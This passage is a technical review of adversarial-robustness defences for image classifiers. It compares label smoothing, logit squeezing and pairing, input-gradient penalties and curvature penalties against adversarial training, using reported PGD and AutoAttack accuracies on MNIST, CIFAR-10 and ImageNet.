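The change of temperature also makes the logits larger. If T is 100 and the first network gives an image a 90% probability for one class and 10% for another, the second network needs logits about 220 apart to match it. At a temperature of 1, a gap that large stalls a cross-entropy attack.

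In *Defensive Distillation Is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner adjusted an existing attack to account for the change of scale. They reported that distilled networks resisted targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong class, no better than undefended networks.

### Label smoothing, logit squeezing and logit pairing

Label smoothing produces soft labels without a first network. It takes the usual label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and moves it part of the way towards an even split over all N classes:

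$$y_{\text{smooth}} = y - \alpha\left(y - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets a label of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit leads the others by about 4.5. With ordinary labels, a bigger lead always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. With α = 0.95, which some of the defences below use, the labels are 0.145 and 0.095, and the loss is lowest at a lead of only 0.42.

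Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, point out that label smoothing still permits very large logits as long as they are close together. They tested a method that penalises the size of the logits themselves, which they called logit squeezing. In one common form, the trainer minimises

$$\sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \beta\,\lVert Z \rVert_F$$

where Z holds all the logits for a batch of images, and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

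The same paper introduced two kinds of logit pairing. Both add a penalty on the squared distance between the logits f(x) and f(x′) of two images:

$$J + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{mean}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert^2$$

J is the usual training loss. In clean logit pairing, the two images are unperturbed training images picked at random. They usually belong to different classes, so the penalty works against the classification task. Kannan and colleagues included clean logit pairing only as a control and were surprised when it seemed to give robustness. They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried logit squeezing.

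In adversarial logit pairing, x′ is an adversarial version of x. The penalty encourages the network to give both versions the same scores for every class, while adversarial training only encourages the same answer. The method searches for adversarial examples at every training step, so it is an early stacked defence, though people often discuss it with the methods that need little computation.

### The claim that smoothing can replace adversarial training

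In Kannan and colleagues' tests on MNIST, logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.3, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, clean logit pairing kept 39.1% and adversarial training 44.4%. Both logit methods take less computation than adversarial training, but they needed random Gaussian noise on the training images to reach these accuracies.

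Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, went further and claimed that such methods could match or beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their reasoning starts from a linear approximation of the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the answer from the correct class y to a rival class r:

$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_r}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_r \rVert_1}$$

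The top of the fraction is the correct class's lead, and the bottom is the rate at which the best one-step attack closes it. If the lead is 2 and the rate is 100, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker needs to change each value by 0.02, or about 5/255. Shafahi and colleagues measured adversarially trained networks and found that both quantities had shrunk, the rate much more than the lead. They therefore asked whether shrinking the logits directly would also reduce the rate.

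Dividing all logits by the same number reduces the lead and the rate by the same factor, so ε_L is unchanged. In MNIST experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, label smoothing alone and logit squeezing alone both left 0% accuracy under white-box PGD, and training with Gaussian noise alone left about 12%. Combining squeezing with the same noise left 79.13%, still well below the 93.20% of adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that noise makes the network keep its gradients small around the training images as well as at the images themselves.

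The CIFAR-10 results looked better. One squeezed network had 92.68% clean accuracy and 48.78% accuracy under 20-step PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss at 8/255, compared with 87.25% and 46.90% for Mądry and colleagues' network. It also took less computation to train, because it used 160,000 ordinary iterations and the adversarial recipe requires as much computation as 640,000.

A longer attack reversed the comparison. A second squeezed network, trained with more noise, kept 49.73% accuracy after 20 attack steps, 42.36% after 100 and 40.94% after 1,000. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.04% under AutoAttack, a harder test. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their network is less robust to long attacks than the adversarially trained one. In its favour, they cite its speed, its clean accuracy and its better results against attacks transferred from another model.

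They also argued that their gradients were not masked, because PGD reduced accuracy to 0% once they removed the limit on the perturbation. This only shows that the attack had not failed completely. One of their label-smoothed networks shows two other warning signs of masking, because its accuracy was 33.89% under 20-step PGD but 2.04% under FGSM and about 10% under copied attacks. That row may contain an error, since guessing would also give 10%, but they should have explained it.

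On CIFAR-100, a network trained with logit squeezing kept 26.00% accuracy against a 200-step PGD attack, while an adversarially trained network kept 16.50%. The adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, because the attack used to train it apparently took only two steps.

### Independent tests of squeezing and pairing

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already tested logit squeezing and both kinds of pairing with a much more thorough search. Kannan and colleagues had not released their squeezing or clean-pairing models, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, with Gaussian noise as the original paper recommends. They tried many combinations of step size and number of steps for PGD, then restarted the best one from up to 10,000 random points on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget on CIFAR-10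 was 16/255, twice the usual, so the CIFAR-10 figures are lower than most in the literature.

| Training method | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training, all images perturbed | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
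| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |
| Adversarial training, half the images perturbed | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |

Logit squeezing has the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy in the table under the default attack, but it drops below every adversarially trained network under the strongest attack. On MNIST, its accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.0% when the attack took 200 larger steps from one starting point, and restarts lowered it further. Adversarially trained networks also lost accuracy, but only 7 to 11 points on MNIST.

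Plots of the loss around individual images help explain the gap. For the squeezed and paired networks, Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima, where a gradient attack can get stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a successful attack. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, did not solve the problem either. From a single start, it left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy.

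These results cast doubt on the remaining 40.94% in the CIFAR-10 claim by Shafahi and colleagues, but do not directly refute it, because they used a larger network, stronger squeezing and a smaller budget. Shafahi and colleagues tested nine restarts with a short attack, and 1,000 steps without restarts, whereas the attacks that broke the other squeezed networks combined long runs with many restarts.

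Label smoothing has also failed as a defence when used alone. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that more attack steps (Summers and Dinneen, 2018) and adaptive attacks (Tramèr and colleagues) defeat it in ordinarily trained networks.

### Adversarial logit pairing as a stacked defence

Kannan and colleagues reported their largest gain on ImageNet, where adding logit pairing to adversarial training raised accuracy under targeted attacks from 3.9% to 27.9% at a budget of 16/255. In a separate comparison on a different network, pairing reached 30.2% and label smoothing alone reached 1.6%. All the ImageNet attacks used ten steps or fewer. The gains from pairing were much smaller on MNIST, from 93.2% to 96.4%, and on SVHN, from 44.4% to 46.9%.

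Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a released ImageNet model with up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. The loss was sometimes lower and bumpier close to the image than in an undefended network. PGD still succeeded, though it generally needed more steps.

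This test does not settle whether pairing helps adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. Mosbach and colleagues also note that the attacked model's classification loss used only clean images, and adversarial examples appeared only in the pairing penalty. The original paper mainly recommended combining pairing with training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

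Mosbach and colleagues did test that combination, and the table above shows small, inconsistent effects. When half the training images were adversarial, pairing raised accuracy by 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10. When all of them were, it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so random error of about a point either way is likely, and only the 3.2-point gain stands out clearly from that error.

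Their results on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, also suggest why the original paper reported such a large gain. Kannan and colleagues had trained their ImageNet models on targeted adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues objected that this departs from the inner maximisation of adversarial training, which seeks the highest loss regardless of which wrong class results. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained on an equal mixture of clean images and targeted examples kept 9.4% accuracy under the strongest attack aimed at random classes. Adding logit pairing raised this to 13.5%. Switching to untargeted examples, without pairing, raised it to 17.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.7%. Adding pairing to the untargeted version gave 20.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 37.4%. Much of the gain that pairing seemed to add to the weak baseline could therefore be achieved by using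 untargeted examples. That improvement depends on the mixture, because untargeted training on adversarial images alone reached only 12.5%.

Mosbach and colleagues accept that logit pairing may add some real robustness, but they could not tell whether the remaining gains came from robustness or from a loss surface that still kept their strongest attack from finding adversarial examples.

### Label smoothing on a well-tuned baseline

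Pang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the combination by adding label smoothing to a well-tuned adversarial training recipe on CIFAR-10 and changing nothing else. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the best smoothing strength raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 49.24% on ResNet-18 and from 52.19% to 53.00% on the larger WideResNet-34-10. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Stronger smoothing reduced the gain, with ResNet-18 falling to 48.83% at α = 0.4.

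These gains are small and slightly overstated, because the best of four smoothing strengths was chosen after the test. But they are probably not just chance, since repeated training runs of a related method on the same WideResNet differed by only about 0.1 points. Smoothing also added 0.44 points to a fast single-step form of adversarial training and 0.25 to another low-compute variant. It added only 0.02 points on a larger network that already used a smooth activation function.

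Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing improves the network's calibration. An adversarially trained network classifies only 80–85% of clean images correctly, so training it on labels that give one class a probability of 1 pushes it towards more confidence than its accuracy justifies. Pang and colleagues also warn about gradient masking, and in their own results a cross-entropy attack did not detect the harm done by stronger smoothing. In 1,000-step attacks on ResNet-18 with ten restarts, raising α from 0.2 to 0.4 barely changed accuracy when the attack used the cross-entropy loss (52.92% to 52.96%), but lowered it from 50.90% to 50.44% when the attack used a Carlini–Wagner loss.

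In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) do the opposite of smoothing. They add a term to adversarial training that widens the gap between the probability of the correct class and those of the others. They apply it only to adversarial images that the network already classifies correctly, because on the others it could lower the correct class's probability further. They report better accuracy under AutoAttack. If this result holds up, making the outputs either less or more confident can help an adversarially trained network a little, so small logits are probably not what makes such a network robust.

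## Penalising input gradients: the closest rival to adversarial training

A gradient penalty aims to reduce only the rate at which an attacker closes the correct class's lead, whereas shrinking a network's logits reduces the lead as well. At each training step, it measures how steeply the loss rises as the pixel values change and penalises steep slopes, while the ordinary loss keeps the correct class ahead. Its derivation starts from the same worst case as adversarial training, and for a linear classifier that worst case has an exact formula.

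### A linear classifier needs no search

Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x + b and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. Multiplying the score by the correct label y gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the attacker does most harm by moving every pixel value by the full ε, in whichever direction lowers the margin:

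$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = y\,(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

The ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the norm is 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower the margin by at most 0.1.

Training normally minimises a loss that falls as the margin m grows, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)). The perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises this loss most, so the inner maximisation of adversarial training has an exact answer:

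$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L = \log\big(1 + e^{-(m - \varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with a norm penalty inside the loss. Because the penalty is inside the loss, it has almost no effect on an image whose margin is already much larger than ε‖w‖₁. Standard ℓ1 regularisation adds ‖w‖₁ outside the loss, so it keeps shrinking the weights however well the classifier does.

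### The first-order penalty for a network

A network's worst case has no such formula, but close to a given image its loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)$$

The argument for the linear classifier now applies to the gradient instead of the weights. Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the right-hand side is largest after an FGSM step, where it equals

$$L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

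Gradient regularisation trains the network on this expression. For attacks measured in another norm, the defender penalises the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest dot product the gradient can have with a perturbation of size one. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Some papers penalise the square of the dual norm instead. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) derives that form by letting the attacker make perturbations of any size, with a penalty that grows with the square of the size.

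The approximation is accurate only for small budgets, even for a linear classifier. For an image with a margin of 2 and a logistic loss of 0.127, an attacker who can lower the margin by 0.5 can raise the loss to 0.20, and the first-order estimate is 0.19. If the attacker can lower the margin by 3, the image is misclassified and the true loss is 1.31, but the estimate is only 0.48, because the slope at a confidently classified image gives little information about a distant boundary.

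In a network, the scores themselves also curve. Finlay and Oberman add a term ω(ε) for the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget, and bound the loss after a perturbation v of size up to ε:

$$\ell(x+v) \le \ell(x) + \|v\|\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon)$$

An image is safe if the right-hand side stays below the loss at which mistakes begin. This requires a loss well below that level, a small gradient and a small ω(ε). The gradient penalty directly reduces only the gradient, while the curvature penalties in the next section target the second-order part of ω(ε).

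### Double backpropagation and Jacobian penalties

Training with the penalty requires the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the network's weights, which is a second derivative. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced a method for this, double backpropagation, in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data. A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The trainer adds the norm of this gradient to the loss and differentiates the total with respect to the weights, which requires backpropagating through the first backward pass as well.

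Finlay and Oberman found this too slow for large networks and replaced it with a finite difference. They take a short step of length h from the image along the gradient and compute the loss again. They then divide the rise in loss by h and square the result to get the penalty. Like an attack, the step moves the image in a direction that raises the loss, but it is so small that the method is still measuring a slope rather than training on an attack. With h = 0.01 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the version for ℓ∞ attacks moves each CIFAR-10 pixel value by about a twentieth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. On CIFAR-10 networks, the method ran roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation.

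A related method penalises the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel value. A network can shrink its loss gradient without shrinking these derivatives by making predictions so confident that the factors p_k − y_k in the loss gradient vanish, which only masks the gradient. Penalising the Jacobian rules this out, but computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand on ImageNet.

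Jacobian penalties are still used, though not always to defend against attacks. The penalty in *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) combines the squared slope of each layer's activation functions with the size of the layer's weights. Average accuracy across clean and corrupted datasets was 76.70% with this penalty, 76.36% with an input-gradient penalty and 76.27% with neither. The corruptions were random noise and wrong labels, and Martnishn cautions against extending the results to adversarial perturbations.

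### The early record

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez ran the first thorough test of gradient penalties as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of printed letters, with a squared ℓ2 penalty on the input gradient, computed by double backpropagation. On FGSM examples made against other networks, the penalised networks were generally the most accurate at large budgets. Adversarially trained networks were sometimes slightly more accurate at budgets up to 0.3, the size used in their training.

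The attacks were too weak to establish much. FGSM and its targeted version take only one step, and the adversarially trained networks had also trained only on FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues found that such training gave no robustness to PGD at a large budget. Ross and Doshi-Velez note that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks. They also ran an iterative targeted attack and another that alters a few pixels at a time, but for these they asked people to judge the images instead of measuring accuracy, because the altered digits often resembled the target class. Their concern is reasonable when the attacker has a large budget, but their choice leaves no robust accuracy to compare with later work.

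They also combined the penalty with FGSM training, an early form of stacking. On SVHN, the combination gave the best accuracy under white-box FGSM and under examples made against ordinary networks. No network, including the combined one, resisted examples made against a gradient-penalised network. The following year, the thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) described the robustness from the penalty as "comparable or better than adversarial training", a stronger claim than one-step attacks and a one-step baseline can support.

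Finlay and Oberman used better attacks and a better baseline. They compared squared ℓ1 penalties with seven-step adversarial training on the same CIFAR-10 architecture, and attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-free attack and one that starts far from the original image. They kept the most successful result for each image. Their error rates convert to these accuracies:

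| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty, weaker | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 hours |
| Gradient penalty, stronger | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 hours |

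They describe adversarial training as about 5 points more robust than the gradient penalty, but more than twice as slow to train. That is roughly the robustness gap at 8/255 between the stronger penalty and the network adversarially trained at 2/255. The penalty trails the better adversarially trained network at each budget by 1.7 points at 2/255 and 12.7 points at 8/255. However, it kept 7 points more clean accuracy than the network trained at 8/255.

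Two other claims in the paper need qualifying. Under ℓ2 attacks, it took slightly larger perturbations on average to fool the penalised network than the adversarially trained one (0.81 against 0.74), but the adversarially trained network had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The paper also presents its bound as theoretical support for the measured robustness, but the bound is not a guarantee, because ω(ε) can only be estimated. In one case, the estimated upper bound on the error rate for perturbations of 8/255 was 55.30%, lower than the 58.69% error rate that attacks had produced.

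On ImageNet, their penalised network trained in 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Against perturbations of 2/255, it kept the correct class among its top five guesses for 47% of images, compared with 10% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its figure fell to 4%. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison.

### A matched test on ImageNet

Five years later, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) made that comparison in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They first measured gradients in published models. In Swin-B, a medium-sized vision transformer that processes an image in patches, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. For the adversarially trained model, the norm averaged 11 on images that the model still classified correctly after a ten-step PGD attack and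 76 on the rest. These measurements link robustness to small gradients but do not show that small gradients cause it.

To test that, they trained a Swin-B on unperturbed images to minimise

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the scale on which the network receives its pixel values. The first-order derivation gives the two terms equal weight, so this version penalises gradients one and a half times as heavily. The baseline was PGD-3 adversarial training with a leading published recipe. Both networks started from the same ordinarily trained model and trained for 100 passes through the data, with a lower learning rate and a few other small changes for the penalty. AutoAttack gave these accuracies:

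| Training of Swin-B on ImageNet | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, a gap of 4.54 points. The gap was 1.18 points at 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255. These smaller gaps somewhat understate the advantage of adversarial training because, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out, adversarial training at 1/255 or 2/255 might have done better at those budgets than training at 4/255. Above 4/255 the gap grew, but in a 100-step PGD attack it stayed below ten points at every budget they tried.

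Making the penalty heavier, by changing the two weights to 0.6 and 1.4, raised robust accuracy slightly, to 52.48%, but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The gradient penalty takes less computation than adversarial training, but the gap is smaller than in 2019 because the adversarial baseline now uses three attack steps instead of seven. Ordinary training needs two passes through the network per batch, the gradient penalty five, and PGD-3 training eight. Measured times closely match this count, at 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds per batch. Single-step adversarial training would need only four passes, but it collapsed partway through a run with this network, which the next section examines.

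A smaller test on CIFAR-10 is much weaker evidence than the ImageNet comparison because its adversarial training baseline is poor. At 8/255, the penalty kept 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack against 42.05% for adversarial training, with clean accuracy of 77.74% against 69.81%. These figures look even more favourable to the penalty than the ImageNet ones, but Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% with a well-tuned adversarial training recipe on a network of similar size. The results table gives the baseline's training budget as 4/255, half the test budget, which may explain some of its weakness if that label is correct.

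### Could masking explain the result?

A defence that explicitly shrinks the cross-entropy gradient might only be masking it, so AutoAttack is a useful test because it does not rely on that gradient alone. The penalised Swin-B kept 54% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 51.58% under AutoAttack. The published adversarially trained Swin-B shows a similar drop, from 59.25% under ten-step PGD to 56.16% under AutoAttack. If the penalty had mainly made the network overconfident, changing the loss should have lowered accuracy far more.

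Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also checked for the usual signs of gradient masking. Doubling the number of iterations for every attack except Square Attack lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, and adding the remaining attacks from the extended version of AutoAttack lowered it by 0.08. The gradient-penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy on examples made against the adversarially trained network, so the transferred attack was weaker than the direct one, as it should be. Accuracy approached zero as the perturbation budget grew.

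These checks are more thorough than those behind most defences in the 2018 audit. However, the team that proposed the method ran them, and all use standard attacks. None was designed around the penalty, for instance by first finding points where the loss begins to bend upwards and attacking from there. The history of adaptive attacks is a reason to treat 51.58% as provisional, though a fall to near zero seems unlikely because AutoAttack's different attacks agree so well.

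### Why smooth activations matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the disappointing earlier results of gradient penalties largely to ReLU, the activation function that most older image classifiers used. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape but bend gradually, and transformers such as Swin use GeLU.

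A single ReLU unit shows why the jump in slope makes the penalty hard to minimise. Suppose the unit computes a·max(0, wx + b). While wx + b is positive, the output has slope aw with respect to x, and the penalty on that slope does not depend on b. Lowering b far enough would switch the unit off and remove the slope, but the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent on the penalty does not change b. With GeLU, the slope changes gradually as b changes, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty by adjusting b too. The penalty for a whole ReLU network has many such jumps, and following its derivative may not reduce it.

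To measure the effect, the team took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or SiLUs. Clean accuracy fell to 0%, so they briefly retrained both modified versions, and did the same with the ReLU version. They then trained copies of all three for 50 passes through ImageNet, with either the penalty or PGD-3 adversarial training.

| Activation in ResNet-50 | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack at 4/255 | PGD-3, clean | PGD-3, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
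|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. With either of the two smooth activations tested, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training's robust accuracy and slightly exceeded its clean accuracy.

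The experiment shows that smoothness matters a great deal under this recipe, but smoothness does not fully explain earlier results. The ReLU network reached only 16.94% clean accuracy, which means that training broke down, and a weaker penalty might have produced a usable network. Finlay and Oberman had trained ReLU networks with 90.98% clean accuracy and 41.31% robust accuracy at 8/255. Their results predate AutoAttack, which would probably lower the robust accuracy, but they used a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain all of the robustness. They also worked on an easier dataset, squared the penalty and used finite differences, any of which might make ReLU less of an obstacle.

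Poor tuning of the optimiser may also explain some earlier failures. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks broke down at the required penalty strength if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. The size of the gradient changes enormously early in training, so a step that is safe at one moment can be destructive soon after.

### The remaining gap

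The penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B networks are almost identical at the clean images, where their gradients have the same average ℓ2 norm, 0.31, and their average curvature relative to the gradient is 2.15 and 2.17. A short way along the path that an attack takes, the gradient, curvature and loss of the penalised network rise faster. The penalty controls the slope only at the training image, while PGD training uses points elsewhere in the permitted region. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network overfits to the clean images by learning a loss that is flat specifically at those images.

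Two other differences are harder to interpret. The adversarially trained network nearly always has large gradients on clean images that it misclassifies, whereas many of the penalised network's are small. The adversarially trained network also has many more gradient values close to zero in the green colour channel. The team could not explain the green pattern, and doubling the penalty on that channel slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

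The size of the gradient may not be the only property that matters. In both robust networks, the gradient concentrates on the edges of objects, while in the ordinary network it avoids them. The team trained another Swin-B to make the gradient of a likely class's logit point in the same direction as a map of the image's edges. This loss ignores the gradient's length, yet the network kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 76.80% clean accuracy. They take this as evidence that gradients resembling the image cause robustness. But training for direction may also have shortened the gradients, which could explain the robustness instead. When they aligned the absolute values, the network met the training objective with a gradient whose sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and it gained no robustness.

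### A penalty without input gradients

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, August 2026) proposes a way to penalise sensitivity without computing an input gradient. Despite its title, the method does not search for perturbations during training, so it counts as non-adversarial here.

The idea depends on the fact that, for any list of values z, applying ReLU has the same effect as removing the part of z that lies along some vector v of length one. If z = (3, −4, −3), then v = (0, −0.8, −0.6) and the part along v is 5v = (0, −4, −3). Subtracting it leaves (3, 0, 0), the output of ReLU. The vector v comes directly from the values in the forward pass.

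Johnson and Rim make this replacement at every layer and multiply out the result. The network becomes a fixed linear part plus a correction that depends on the image and acts in only a few directions, at most one for each layer of ReLUs. Their MNIST network has seven such directions, out of 784 input dimensions. These directions matter to attackers. AutoAttack fooled an ordinary network on 28.01% of test images, and removing the seven directions from the perturbations reduced this to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

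During training, the method takes the change that ReLU makes at a layer, passes it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs, and adds a random multiple of the result to the logits. It then penalises the network if the altered logits no longer support its original prediction. This takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. PGD-3 training takes 13.4 seconds per pass through the data by the paper's estimate, and the new method takes 12.7, so it saves much time only compared with the 40-step training common on MNIST.

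The budgets in the next table are fractions of the image's own ℓ2 length, and AutoAttack produced all the accuracies.

| ℓ2 budget, relative to the image | Ordinary training | Householder penalty | PGD-3 training | PGD-40 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
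| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD-3 training up to a budget of 0.02, but at that budget the undefended network still classifies 98.63% of images correctly, so no method can add much robustness. At larger budgets, which are more informative, the penalty clearly helps, but clearly less than adversarial training does. Against ℓ∞ attacks, which none of the networks had trained on, the penalty trailed PGD training at every budget tested, with 70.05% accuracy at 0.1 compared with 86.47% for PGD-3.

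Some of the small differences may also come from selection, because the penalised network was chosen as the best of 25 random starts on validation images. Johnson and Rim call for replication across random starts and make no claim beyond MNIST. They attribute the decline at larger budgets to the expansion, which describes the network only near the original image. The gradient penalty has a similar limit on ImageNet, although it reaches useful accuracy on that much harder task.

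### Adding the penalty to adversarial training

There is very little evidence on how well combining gradient penalties with adversarial training works against modern attacks. The 2017 experiment that combined them on SVHN used only weak attacks. In a better test, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their adversarially trained Swin-B for one more pass through ImageNet, applying the gradient penalty to PGD-3 adversarial images. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%.

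A gain of 0.37 points from a single run is too small to attribute confidently to the penalty. The original network did not get an extra pass of plain adversarial training, so the additional training alone might have produced the change. Clean accuracy also fell by 0.58 points, so the network may just have traded accuracy for robustness in the usual way.

The effect may be small, because adversarial training had already reduced Swin-B's average gradient about a hundredfold, leaving less for the penalty to correct. But one pass is short compared with the 100 the network had already completed, and a penalty present from the start could lead training to a different solution. Settling the question would take full training runs with and without the penalty, at several strengths and from several random starts, compared at equal clean accuracy.

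## Penalising curvature, and repairing single-step adversarial training

A gradient penalty limits how steeply the loss rises at the training image, but not the curvature of the loss, which is how fast that slope changes as an attacker moves away from the image. Some methods penalise curvature as a substitute for adversarial training, but they work somewhat less well. Similar penalties have been more useful for stabilising adversarial training with a single attack step, the form that needs the least computation but is prone to sudden collapse.

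### What a first-order penalty misses

Adding one more term to the linear approximation of the loss gives

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of pixel values. The gradient term contains δ once and the curvature term contains it twice, so scaling a perturbation from 2/255 up to 8/255 multiplies the gradient term by 4 and the curvature term by 16. Suppose that at 2/255 the slope adds 0.10 to the loss and the curvature adds 0.05. At 8/255 they add 0.40 and 0.80, so the share due to curvature grows from a third to two-thirds.

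This may be why Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty trailed adversarial training by 1.7 points at 2/255 but by 12.7 at 8/255. The correspondence is rough, because accuracy does not change in proportion to the loss.

In the extreme case, the gradient at the image is zero and the penalty has nothing to reduce. Let t be the number of steps, on the 0-to-255 scale, by which an attacker changes every pixel value along some fixed direction, and suppose the loss is

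$$L(t) = 0.05 + 0.02\,t^2$$

The slope of the loss is zero at t = 0. The loss is only 0.13 at t = 2, but it reaches 1.33 at t = 8. With two classes, the network gives the wrong answer once the loss passes log 2, or about 0.69, which happens just before t = 6. FGSM would miss this error because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. PGD with a random start would probably find it, since the slope is already 0.04 at t = 1 and following it increases the loss.

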